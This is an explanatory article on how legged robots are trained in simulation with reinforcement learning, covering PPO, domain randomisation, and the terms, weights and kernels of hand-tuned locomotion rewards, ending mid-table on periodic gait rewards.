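# Hand-tuned reward terms and adversarial motion priors in legged robot locomotion

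## How a legged robot is trained in simulation

Legged robots usually have an electric motor at each joint. The common kinds are quadrupeds, many of them about the size of a dog, and humanoids, which have two legs, two arms and a torso. Both need a controller, a program that computes what every joint should do next, many times a second. For a long time, engineers built controllers from simplified physical models of the robot. Today they commonly use reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring actions more likely. The trained network, called the policy, maps what the robot senses to targets for its joints.

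Engineers usually write the reward as a sum of formulas, called reward terms, each multiplied by a number called its weight, and adjust the terms and weights by hand until the robot walks acceptably. An adversarial motion prior replaces part of that sum with a score learned from recordings of animals or people. Both approaches use the same training procedure, which almost always runs in a simulator. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) explain in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that this is because a stable gait (the order and timing in which the feet touch the ground) typically takes tens of millions of interactions to learn. On a real robot, that would take months of continuous running, break many parts, and require a person standing by to pick the robot up.

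### One training step

Fifty times per simulated second, the policy controlling a quadruped with twelve motorised joints, three per leg, receives a list of numbers called the observation. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), the observation contains the body's speed and turning rate, the direction of gravity relative to the body (which shows how far the robot is tilting), the angle and speed of every joint, the policy's previous output, the height of the ground at 108 points around the robot, and the command, which is the speed and direction in which the robot should go. The inputs have changed little since. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists nearly the same ones for several quadrupeds, 235 numbers in all, of which 187 are terrain heights.

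The policy's output is one number per joint, a target angle, often in the form of an offset from a default standing pose. Motors produce torque (turning force), not angles, so something has to convert one into the other. That is the job of the proportional-derivative controller, or PD controller, a short formula that runs separately for each joint:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $q^*$ the target angle, $q$ the current angle and $\dot{q}$ the speed of the joint. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that resists fast movement. The gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ set the spring's stiffness and the damper's strength. If $K_p$ is 20 newton-metres per radian, a joint that lags its target by 0.1 radian (about six degrees) gets 2 newton-metres of torque, minus the damping. A leg that carries weight never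 quite reaches its target, and a policy can press harder on the ground by setting a target that the leg cannot reach.

The PD loop can run much faster than the policy. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) run the policy at 50 Hz and the PD controller at 10,000 Hz on Bolt, a small open-source biped. According to Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, exploration during training is easier when the policy outputs position targets rather than torques. That seems plausible, because a robot given random targets near a standing pose wobbles, while one given random torques collapses before it has learned anything.

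The simulator then takes the torques, works out the contact forces under the feet and moves the robot forward in time. Rudin and colleagues use four physics steps of 5 milliseconds for each decision of the policy. From the new state the program computes the reward,

$$r = \sum_i w_i\, r_i ,$$

where each $r_i$ is a reward term and each $w_i$ its weight (Rudin and colleagues have nine terms), and the next step begins. If the robot's body hits the ground, the episode ends early and the robot starts afresh. This early ending is called termination. A robot that stays up carries on until a time limit, 20 simulated seconds in this case.

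### What the policy maximises

Reward at a single instant is a poor guide, because a lunge that gains speed now may end in a fall half a second later. Training therefore aims at the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that varies between episodes, such as commands, terrain and the random noise the policy adds to its actions to explore. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rudin and colleagues set it to 0.99, so at fifty steps per second a reward one second away counts for about 61% of its full value, and one five seconds away for about 8%. The robot receives no reward after an episode terminates, so a fall lowers its total reward even without a specific penalty,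 as long as the rewards it misses would have been positive on balance.

Researchers have to find by experiment how far ahead the sum of future rewards must reach. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut it off after a fixed number of steps. Their simulated humanoid learned to avoid falls with a cut-off of 48 steps, about one second, but not with 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds.

The algorithm usually used for this maximisation is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between letting the robots act under a fixed policy, while the program stores what happens, and using the stored data to update the policy. For each stored action, the program estimates the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is how much better the discounted rewards were than a second network, the critic, had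 predicted. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The difficulty is that the stored data describe the old policy. If the policy changes a lot on the strength of one batch, the data no longer apply to it. PPO therefore maximises a clipped quantity,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

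in which $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable than it was, there is nothing to gain from pushing it further until fresh data arrive. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated control tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and no clipping at all scored −0.39, though a single task that went very badly accounts for the minus sign. Sabatini and colleagues still call PPO the de facto standard for legged robots.

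### Thousands of robots at once

PPO discards each batch of data after using it, so it needs a lot of data. Earlier set-ups ran the physics on ordinary processors and the networks on a graphics processor (GPU), and spent much of their time copying data between the two. Rudin and colleagues used NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator to run everything on one workstation GPU, and trained 4,096 copies of the quadruped ANYmal in parallel. The copies share one policy. Each takes 24 steps, about half a second of motion, and PPO updates the policy on the combined batch of 98,304 steps before the copies continue. Robots that cross their patch of terrain move on to a harder one.

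On flat ground, training took under four minutes. Rough terrain, with slopes, stairs and obstacles, took under twenty minutes and 1,500 updates, which used about 147 million steps, or about 34 days of experience for a single robot. According to the same paper, comparable earlier projects had needed between 12 and 120 hours of training. Adding more simulated robots helps only up to a point. For a given batch size, more robots means fewer consecutive steps from each, and the algorithm struggled to learn from less than about half a second of continuous motion. Using between 2,048 and 4,096 robots gave the best trade-off for this task.

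Training speed matters for reward design because engineers find the weights mostly by trial and error. The policies of Rudin and colleagues always learned to trot, but they often dragged a leg or held the body oddly high or low, and the team had to tune the weights to get a policy fit for the real robot. Each change to a weight requires another training run, so ten changes would take fifty days at 120 hours a run, but only an afternoon at twenty minutes a run. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, describe the same loop with hardware included, in which they deploy the policy, see where the simulation was wrong, correct the simulation and train again.

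Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU, and deployed them on the real robots. They used a reward with few terms and an algorithm that reuses old data. Bohlinger and Peters report training the G1 on mildly rough ground in 2.5 minutes with one data-centre GPU and 0.77 minutes with four. Those times exclude start-up and compilation, and the results are so far only in simulation. PPO failed to reach Bohlinger and Peters's target within an hour, but that target was set for a different algorithm.

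Other policies take longer to train than these. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports about three hours of training for a Unitree Go1 quadruped policy. *PRIOR* (2026), which trains a humanoid with simulated depth cameras, runs only 1,024 copies of the robot on one GPU and needs about 12,000 updates. An engineer tuning a reward today might wait from a few minutes to several hours for each attempt.

### The gap between simulator and robot

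A policy that walks well in simulation may fall over immediately on the real robot because of differences between the two, known as the sim-to-real gap. Bao and colleagues trace the gap to errors in the robot's modelled masses and centres of mass, to motors, contact physics and sensors, and to numerical shortcuts in the simulator. For example, simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque, while a real motor responds late and can produce only limited torque. Training with the perfect motor favours abrupt, finely timed actions that destabilise the real robot. Roux and colleagues found that motor delay and joint friction were indispensable to model on the robot Bolt. Without an accurate model of joint friction, the robot collapsed as soon as they deployed the policy.

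One remedy is to measure the robot more carefully. The other is domain randomisation, which means varying the uncertain quantities during training, so that the policy has to cope with a whole range of robots and floors and (with luck) the real ones fall inside it. Some ranges from published work:

| What varies | Range in training | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.25 | ANYmal quadruped (Rudin and colleagues) |
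| Sideways or forward push | up to 1 m/s, every 10 s | ANYmal quadruped |
| Noise on measured joint angles | ±0.01 radian | ANYmal quadruped |
| Masses of the robot's parts | 80% to 120% of nominal | Bolt biped (Roux and colleagues) |
| Joint friction coefficient | 0.01 to 0.1 | Bolt biped |
| Motor delay | 0 to 2 simulation steps | Bolt biped |
| Extra load on the body | −5 to +5 kg | ZERITH Z1 humanoid (*PRIOR*) |
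| PD gains | 90% to 110% of nominal | ZERITH Z1 humanoid |

Frey and colleagues point out that randomising over wide ranges produces an average policy, which works on many robots but is optimal for none of them. Randomisation also does not cover every difference between simulation and reality. The terrain map that ANYmal builds from its laser scanner was worse than the simulated one, so Rudin and colleagues had to limit the real robot to 0.6 m/s.

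### Why "go forward" is not enough

A person asked to walk forward knows without being told to stay upright, alternate feet, go no faster than is comfortable and avoid stamping. PPO's only guide to how the robot should move is the number that the reward formula returns. If that number is forward speed, a walk, a hop and a skid on the knees earn the same reward at the same speed, and training settles on whichever it happens to find and improve first.

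When Rudin and colleagues applied their set-up to Cassie, a two-legged robot, it did not produce a walking gait until they added a reward for standing on one foot. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a robot modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped machine from the film *Interstellar*. When the reward for heading towards the goal dominated, the robot got there in twisting, frog-like hops. When a reward for spin, meant to make it roll, dominated instead, it rocked on the spot. *DeepTransition* (2023), on quadrupeds, caps the reward for forward progress because a policy could otherwise exploit flaws in the simulated physics to reach unrealistic speeds.

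Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores highly on the reward as written by doing something other than the task its designer had in mind. A single behaviour of this sort is called an exploit. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern as getting "what you asked for but not what you wanted" in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. According to the summary in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Skalse and colleagues (2022) formally define a reward function as hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward, the one that would capture what the designer wants.

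## The terms of a hand-tuned locomotion reward

Engineers mostly deal with hops, skids and similar exploits by adding terms to the reward. Published rewards for walking commonly have eight to about twenty terms, and only a few of them describe the goal. The rest discourage ways of reaching the goal that waste energy, look wrong or would damage a real robot. Papers usually sort the terms into three groups. The task reward defines the goal, usually to follow a commanded speed and turning rate. Regularisation terms penalise effort, abrupt control and stress on the hardware. Style terms shape how the robot moves.

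### Nine terms for a quadruped

Close variants of the nine reward terms that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal were still in use in 2026. The table gives the weights that Rudin and colleagues printed in 2021 and the weights for ANYmal in Isaac Lab, a newer simulation framework from NVIDIA, as Sabatini and colleagues list them.

| Term | Formula | Weight printed in 2021 | Weight in Isaac Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
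| Horizontal velocity tracking | $\phi(v^*_{xy} - v_{xy})$ | 1 | 1 |
| Turning rate tracking | $\phi(\omega^*_z - \omega_z)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vertical speed | $-v_z^2$ | 4 | 2 |
| Roll and pitch rate | $-\lVert \omega_{xy} \rVert^2$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | $-\lVert \ddot{q} \rVert^2 - \lVert \dot{q} \rVert^2$ | 0.001 | 0.00000025 |
| Joint torque | $-\lVert \tau \rVert^2$ | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
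| Action rate | $-\lVert \dot{q}^* \rVert^2$ | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Collisions | $-n_{\text{collision}}$ | 0.001 | 1 |
| Foot air time | $\sum_f (t_{\text{air},f} - 0.5)$ | 2 | 0.125 |

Here $v$ is the velocity of the robot's body and $\omega$ its rate of rotation, while $q$ and $\tau$ are joint angles and torques as before. One dot means a rate of change, two dots an acceleration, and an asterisk a commanded or target value. The directions $x$ and $y$ are horizontal and $z$ is vertical, so $\omega_z$ is turning left or right, while $\omega_{xy}$ combines roll (tipping sideways) with pitch (tipping forwards or backwards). Squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. A collision is a contact at a knee or lower leg, or between a foot and a vertical surface such as the face of a stair. The air-time term rewards long steps, which Rudin and colleagues wanted because they look better. Isaac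 Lab's versions differ slightly. Its joint-motion term covers only acceleration, and its action rate is the change in the policy's output from one time step to the next.

The two tracking terms define the task, and the next two penalise unwanted motion of the body. The terms for joint motion, torque and action rate keep the effort low and the control smooth. Only the collision term protects the hardware from bad contacts. No term in the list directly sets the robot's posture, though many longer lists include one that does.

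### The tracking kernel

The function $\phi$ is a bell-shaped curve, often called a kernel:

$$\phi(e) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e \rVert^2}{0.25}\right)$$

The kernel returns 1 when the error $e$ is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows, so the tracking reward always lies between zero and its weight. A plain penalty on the squared error would also favour accurate tracking, but it has no lower limit, so a robot that tumbles early in training could lose more reward in a moment than it would earn from a second of good walking.

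The disadvantage is that the curve is nearly flat at both ends. Reducing the speed error from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s raises $\phi$ by only 0.02. The same improvement from 0.4 to 0.3 m/s raises it by 0.17, and from 0.1 m/s to zero by 0.04. A robot that cannot walk yet therefore gets little guidance from a fast command. However, training draws commands at random, so other copies of the robot receive slow commands and start on the steep part of the curve. A robot that already walks well gains almost nothing by removing the last few centimetres per second of error, and it may accept that error to use less torque.

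The number that divides the squared error sets the width of the bell, and researchers choose it differently. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a wide bell to train ANYmal-D and the humanoid Fourier GR-1 to cross stepping stones, gaps and narrow beams. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used a narrow one for TOCABI, a 1.80 m, 100 kg humanoid. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) left the error unsquared for the small quadruped Unitree A1. The table shows how much of the full tracking reward remains at three sizes of error.

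| Kernel for linear velocity | Error 0.2 m/s | Error 0.5 m/s | Error 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\exp(-e^2)$, He and colleagues | 96% | 78% | 37% |
| $\exp(-e)$, Escontrela and colleagues | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, Rudin and colleagues | 85% | 37% | 2% |
| $\exp(-e^2/0.15)$, Cha and colleagues | 77% | 19% | 0.1% |

A wide kernel barely lowers the reward for an error of 0.2 m/s. That tolerance is plausibly useful on stepping stones, where the robot must sometimes shorten a stride to land on the next stone. A narrow kernel gives high reward only for accurate tracking, but a robot far from its target speed gets almost no extra reward for moving closer to it. The unsquared version has a pointed peak instead of a rounded one, so even a small error noticeably lowers the reward.

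### Why the weights differ so much

The weights printed in 2021 range from 4 down to 0.00002, which makes sense given the units of the terms. Suppose the command is 1.0 m/s forwards with no turn. The robot moves forwards at 0.8 m/s without turning, its body rises at 0.1 m/s, it rolls and pitches at a combined 0.5 radians per second, and each of its twelve joints exerts 20 newton-metres.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
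|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity tracking | $1 \times \exp(-0.2^2/0.25)$ | +0.852 |
| Turning rate tracking | $0.5 \times \exp(0)$ | +0.5 |
| Vertical speed | $-4 \times 0.1^2$ | −0.04 |
| Roll and pitch rate | $-0.05 \times 0.5^2$ | −0.0125 |
| Joint torque | $-0.00002 \times 12 \times 20^2$ | −0.096 |

Without the other four terms, the sum is about 1.204. The torque term has the smallest weight of the nine but produces the largest deduction, because the twelve squared torques add up to 4,800, while the squared vertical speed is 0.01. The size of a weight can be judged only with the unit and typical size of the quantity it multiplies. If the program measured torque in kilonewton-metres, the same penalty would need a weight of 20.

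The weights determine how much of one quantity the policy can trade for another. With these numbers, rising at 0.1 m/s incurs the same penalty as exerting about 13 newton-metres in every joint. Closing the gap to the commanded speed would add 0.148 to the reward, and the policy will do that only if the added penalties for torque, bouncing and so on total less than 0.148. A robot that stood still despite the command would receive 0.518 from the two tracking terms, nearly all of it for not turning.

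Rudin and colleagues multiply every weight by the policy's time step of 0.02 seconds, so the step in the example is worth 0.024. This converts a reward per second into a reward per step, so a policy that ran twice as often would collect about the same total each second. Multiplying all the terms by the same factor does not change which behaviour scores best, because that depends only on the ratios between the weights.

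Ratios that suit one robot may not suit another. Rudin and colleagues could keep theirs when they trained the closely related ANYmal B, and also when they put an arm on ANYmal C that added about 20% to its weight. The Unitree A1, however, weighs about a quarter as much as ANYmal. If its legs were equally long, it would need about a quarter of the torque, so the penalty on squared torques would be about 16 times smaller. Isaac Lab compensates with a torque weight of 0.0002 for the A1, 20 times the value for ANYmal, but Rudin and colleagues report that they reduced the torque penalties for the A1. They also changed its motor model, PD gains and default pose, so the two choices are hard to compare, but there is evidently no agreed rule for adapting a reward weight to another robot.

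### What the penalties prevent

**Unwanted body motion.** Walking on level ground needs little vertical speed, so the term $-v_z^2$ penalizes bouncing, which wastes energy and causes impacts. The term $-\lVert \omega_{xy} \rVert^2$ penalizes rocking in roll and pitch, which shakes the sensors and brings the robot closer to tipping over.

The formula for vertical speed penalises climbing as well as bouncing, though. The hardest stairs that Rudin and colleagues used for training have steps 0.2 m high and 0.3 m deep. A robot that climbs them at a commanded 0.75 m/s rises at 0.5 m/s on average. With a weight of 4, the penalty is then 1.0, which cancels the whole reward for forward speed. If the robot slows to 0.45 m/s, it earns 0.70 for tracking and loses 0.36 to the penalty, for a total of 0.34. So a term meant to stop bouncing also favours slow climbing. The robots of He and colleagues cross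 harder terrain, and their reward gives vertical speed a weight of 1 against 5 for velocity tracking. Relative to tracking, that is a twentieth of the 2021 weight.

**Effort.** This term penalizes the sum of squared joint torques. An electric motor's current is roughly proportional to its torque, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so squared torque is a fair stand-in for heating. Squaring also favors spreading the load across joints, since two joints at 20 newton-metres add 800 to the sum and one at 40 adds 1,600. The penalty cannot reach zero while the legs carry weight, but straighter legs reduce it, so it discourages walking in a deep crouch.

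Some rewards penalise both torque and mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses both penalties for a Unitree Go2 quadruped that carries an arm and has to keep walking when a motor fails. The two penalties discourage different kinds of waste. A robot that holds a crouch without moving uses no mechanical power, but the torque needed to hold the position still heats its motors.

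**Smoothness.** A policy can set any target it likes at each step, including one that jumps back and forth fifty times a second. A real motor is too slow to follow such a signal, and trying to do so wears out its gears. The usual remedy is a penalty on the change between successive actions:

$$r = -\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

This formula also charges for smooth movement, because a leg that swings steadily needs a steadily moving target. Zhong and colleagues add a term that compares three successive targets:

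$$r = -\lVert q^*_t - 2q^*_{t-1} + q^*_{t-2} \rVert^2$$

If a target moves by 0.1 radian in the same direction at every step, the first formula gives a penalty of 0.01 each time and the second gives none. If the target alternates between 0 and 0.1, the first penalty is still 0.01 but the second is 0.04. The second formula therefore singles out trembling much better. Penalties on joint acceleration have a similar purpose, but they apply to the resulting movement rather than the command, so they also penalize jolts from the ground.

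**Contacts.** A collision term counts contacts by parts of the robot that should not touch anything. Other terms discourage hard landings. On ANYmal-D, He and colleagues penalise only the part of a foot's contact force above 700 newtons. Cha and colleagues set the threshold for TOCABI's landings at 1,100 newtons, about 12% more than the robot's weight. They also penalise a foot that comes down faster than 1.5 m/s in the last 10 cm above the ground.

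A slip term penalizes the speed of each foot while it is on the ground. This discourages skating, in which the robot pushes itself along on sliding feet. Skating can work well in a simulator but may not work on a real floor. A planted foot works on any floor with enough grip, but the force on a sliding foot depends directly on the floor's friction, and the simulator's friction value is a guess.

**Joint limits.** A simulated joint that reaches the end of its range simply stops, whereas a real joint may hit a metal stop at speed. He and colleagues start charging before that point:

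$$r = -\sum_j \max\left(\lvert q_j \rvert - 0.9\, q_{\text{lim},j},\ 0\right)$$

The penalty is zero until a joint reaches 90% of its position limit and then grows in proportion to the excess. Similar terms penalize joint speeds above 90% of the maximum and torques above 80% of the maximum. Unlike squared penalties, these terms don't affect ordinary walking, so their weights need less careful tuning.

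**Posture.** The usual way to keep a body level is to penalise the squared length of the horizontal part of the gravity direction, measured in the body's own frame. For a tilt of $\theta$ this equals $\sin^2\theta$, which is 0.03 at 10 degrees and 0.25 at 30 degrees. Isaac Lab uses this term for its humanoids but not its quadrupeds, probably because a person stays upright on a hill while a dog's back follows the slope. On a 25-degree slope, the steepest that Rudin and colleagues trained on, a quadruped with its body parallel to the ground would be penalised 0.18 times the term's weight at every step.

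Other posture terms pull the joints towards a default pose, and the shape of the formula matters here too. Isaac Lab adds up the absolute deviations, so it penalises any movement of an arm joint away from the default. For GR-1, He and colleagues subtract 0.25 from the squared deviation of the arm joints and penalise only what remains, so each joint can move about half a radian (29 degrees) without penalty. GR-1 learned to swing its arms in time with its steps, although no term in the reward specifies an arm swing.

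### Where task ends and style begins

The division of reward terms into task, regularisation and style varies between papers. He and colleagues put collisions under task and foot slip under style. Rudin and colleagues penalise collisions together with torque and acceleration, and describe all of these penalties as a way to get "smoother, more natural motion". They count vertical speed among the main terms, next to velocity tracking, while He and colleagues put it under style. Escontrela and colleagues treat everything in the hand-written reward except velocity tracking as style, including the terms that others would call regularisation.

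Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. Cha and colleagues class body height under "motion quality" and use a kernel to hold TOCABI's body near 0.92 m. *FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains humanoids to carry loads, pull carts and open doors, which sometimes requires squatting. The operator commands the height, so following it is part of the task. Most cases of this kind can be settled by counting a quantity as part of the task if it appears in the command.

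Penalties on foot slip and torque are hard to classify as either style or function. A foot-slip penalty, for example, makes a robot look better, reduces wear on its feet and makes it more likely to work outside the simulator. The classification matters when someone claims to have replaced the style terms of a reward with something learned. If style means everything except tracking, a recording of a dog has to supply gentle landings and moderate torques as well as a natural-looking gait. If it means only appearance, the engineer still has to write the penalties that protect the motors.

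### From quadrupeds to humanoids

Humanoid rewards tend to be longer, although the number of terms also depends on the authors and the task.

| Robot | Joints the policy controls | Reward terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2 (quadrupeds) | 12 | 8 | Sabatini and colleagues |
| ANYmal B and D (quadrupeds) | 12 | 9 | Sabatini and colleagues |
| ANYmal-D (quadruped) | 12 | 14 | He and colleagues |
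| Unitree Go2 with an arm, walking terms only | 12 | 17 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | 19 | 13 | Sabatini and colleagues |
| Fourier GR-1 (humanoid) | 23 | 16 | He and colleagues |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 37 | 18 | Sabatini and colleagues |
| TOCABI (humanoid) | 12 | 21 | Cha and colleagues |

The counts are approximate. The 14 terms for ANYmal-D exclude two that He and colleagues add in a second stage of training to keep the robot's joints still while it stands. GR-1 has 16 only if each separately weighted group of joints counts as its own term. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers, and both papers that cover quadrupeds and humanoids use more terms for the humanoids.

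One reason is that many of a humanoid's joints have little to do with walking. All twelve joints of a quadruped affect its speed, but the G1's 37 joints include those of its arms and fingers, which can flail with hardly any effect on the tracking reward. Isaac Lab therefore penalises deviations from the default pose separately for the G1's hips, arms and torso, with a weight of 0.1 each, and for its fingers, with a weight of 0.05. The H1 has no finger term, and its weights are 0.2 each for the hips and arms and 0.1 for the torso.

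Another reason is balance on two feet. A humanoid's feet are close together and can hit each other, and its soles should land flat. Cha and colleagues reward TOCABI for putting its feet near computed target positions, which are at least 0.21 m apart sideways, and for pointing them in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues penalise sideways tilt at the ankles with a weight of 2 and displacement of the hips with a weight of 2.5. They also penalise knees that bend past their lower limit. When the robot stands still, they penalise it if one foot is ahead of the other or if its pelvis is not centred between them. GR-1's reward penalises tilt in the torso, pelvis and feet, as well as having both feet off the ground at once.

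The rewards for the H1, G1, GR-1 and TOCABI all lack the penalty on vertical speed found in the quadruped lists. None of the papers discusses this at length, but there is a plausible physical explanation. A walking person's hips rise and fall with every step as the body passes over the supporting leg, so a strong penalty on vertical speed would push a humanoid towards shuffling with bent knees.

TOCABI's reward gives more weight to motion quality than to the task, even though its policy controls only the legs and a separate controller holds the upper body still, which leaves no arm or finger motion to regulate. The weights of its four tracking terms, including one against drifting off course, add up to 5.0, and those of its eleven motion-quality terms add up to about 8.8. Most of those eleven terms are kernels too, so the robot can earn more reward by moving in the prescribed manner than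 by following the command.

Extra terms also conflict with one another. Zhang and colleagues train one network for a robot's legs with a locomotion reward and another for its arms with a separate reward. When a single network was trained on both rewards, it incurred larger penalties at the torso and ankles, and the robot bent unnaturally to compensate for loads on its hands. The two-network version also used the same rewards on the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. This suggests that a long list of terms need not be retuned for every robot, though the two humanoids are fairly similar in size.

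A long list of terms does not guarantee good movement, either. Sabatini and colleagues found that policies for the G1 could reach a high reward under all 18 terms and still move unnaturally. Adjusting the terms is also slow on demanding terrain. A training run took He and colleagues several days, and they list inefficient tuning among their method's limitations.

### Printed weights and working code

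Published reward tables are an unreliable source for the exact numbers behind a result. For example, the 2021 table gives joint motion a weight of 0.001. Suppose that each of ANYmal's twelve joints swings by 0.3 radian to either side twice a second, a moderate movement for a trot. The squared accelerations then add up to about 13,500 on average, and the penalty is 13.5, nine times the most that the two tracking terms can add to the reward. The robot would get a much higher reward by standing still. For joint speed alone, the same weight would give a reasonable penalty of about 0.09. With Isaac Lab's weight, which is 4,000 times smaller, the acceleration penalty is 0.003.

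The collision weight, by contrast, looks too small. At 0.001, a robot could rest a knee on the ground for a whole episode and lose less than a thousandth of its possible tracking reward. Isaac Lab's weight is a thousand times larger. The simplest explanation is that the printed table contains errors and the robots trained with other numbers, although different scaling in the code could also explain some of the gap.

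More recent tables have problems with signs. Cha and colleagues put a minus sign in both the formula and the weight of five regularisation terms, which, taken literally, would reward jerky actions and hard landings. Zhong and colleagues describe a term that penalises movement of a foot on the ground, but print it with a positive formula and a positive weight. They also give the width of their velocity kernel as $\sigma = 0.25$ and divide by $\sigma^2$, or 0.0625, whereas Rudin and colleagues divide by 0.25. With a velocity error of 0.2 m/s, a robot keeps 85% of the tracking reward under Rudin and colleagues' formula and 53% under Zhong and colleagues'. The table alone does not show whether this difference is deliberate.

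These discrepancies affect comparisons between methods. Escontrela and colleagues tested their learned reward against the hand-written one "proposed by Rudin et al.", which they describe as having 13 style terms. The two tracking terms bring the total to 15, but the table in Rudin and colleagues lists only nine terms. The baseline must therefore be a different version of the reward, and a result against it is weak evidence of how the nine printed terms would have performed.

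## Terms that prescribe a gait

Velocity tracking and the usual penalties do not specify a robot's gait. A quadruped can trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together, or pace, moving both legs on one side together. It can also bound, landing on the front pair and then the hind pair, or pronk, jumping off all four feet at once. Engineers who want a particular gait can add gait terms, which range from a small reward for long steps to a schedule of when each foot should touch the ground.

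### Air time and clearance

The mildest gait term in common use is the air-time term from the reward of Rudin and colleagues, which subtracts 0.5 from the number of seconds each foot has just spent off the ground. Programs normally evaluate it only when a foot lands, since otherwise every planted foot would add a penalty of 0.5 at every time step. A swing of 0.2 seconds therefore scores -0.3, one of 0.5 seconds scores zero, and one of 0.7 seconds scores 0.2.

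Short steps lose more reward at each landing, and they also land more often. Before weighting, a foot that shuffles with 0.1-second swings and lands five times a second loses 2.0 per second. A foot that swings for 0.3 seconds and lands every 0.6 seconds loses only 0.33 per second. But a foot that stays on the ground never lands, so it loses nothing. That may be why some of Rudin and colleagues' untuned policies dragged a leg, since none of their nine terms penalises a sliding foot.

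The threshold has to suit the robot. If a small quadruped trots at two cycles per second with each foot in the air half the time, each swing lasts 0.25 seconds, and a threshold of 0.5 seconds penalizes every ordinary step. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* uses 0.175 seconds for the Unitree Go1, so the same steps earn a small reward. Neither version has an upper limit or compares one foot with another, so a pronk scores as well as a trot if the swings last equally long.

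Air time also ignores height. A foot that skims a millimetre above a flat simulated floor wastes little energy, but on a real floor it catches on the first doormat. A clearance term therefore compares the height $h_f$ of each swinging foot with a target $h^*_f$:

$$r_{\text{clear}} = -\sum_f (h^*_f - h_f)^2$$

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* sets the target foot height at 8 cm. With the weight of 30 that Zhong and colleagues use, a foot 5 cm too low reduces the reward by 0.075 at each time step, compared with a maximum reward of 1.0 for tracking the commanded velocity. A fixed target penalises a foot even during take-off and landing, when it has to be near the ground. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, use a target that rises and falls over the course of the step. This requires the program to keep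 track of how far through its step each foot should be.

### Matching the feet to one another

A stricter kind of term rewards certain feet for moving together and others for alternating. The gait term in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* multiplies six factors, two that reward pairs of feet for moving in sync and four that reward pairs for moving out of step, so one badly timed foot lowers the whole product. The term's weight is 10, equal to the weights for linear and turning velocity combined, so the Go1 can earn as much reward by stepping in the right pattern as by matching the commanded velocities.

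Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, also regulate the gait by how long the feet have been on the ground. Their robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm, sometimes uses a leg to hold or push things. The reward enforces a trot on four legs and a three-phase bounce on three. They say this is simpler to implement than a clock and more stable in training. Such terms can fix the order in which the feet step while still letting the policy step faster or slower.

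### A timetable for each foot

The strictest terms fix the timing as well. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, use a clock, the cycle time $\phi$, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts again. Each foot has a swing phase, when it should be in the air, and a stance phase, when it should be planted. The reward for one foot is

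$$r(\phi) = -I_{\text{swing}}(\phi)\, q_{\text{force}} - I_{\text{stance}}(\phi)\, q_{\text{speed}}$$

where each $I$ is 1 during its own phase and 0 during the other. The two measurements, for a foot that carries a force of $F$ newtons and moves at $v$ metres per second, are

$$q_{\text{force}} = 1 - \exp(-F^2/100), \qquad q_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \exp(-2v^2).$$

So the reward penalises force in swing and ignores speed, and does the reverse in stance. Suppose that the swing takes the first half of the cycle:

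| Cycle time | Foot should be | Foot actually | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
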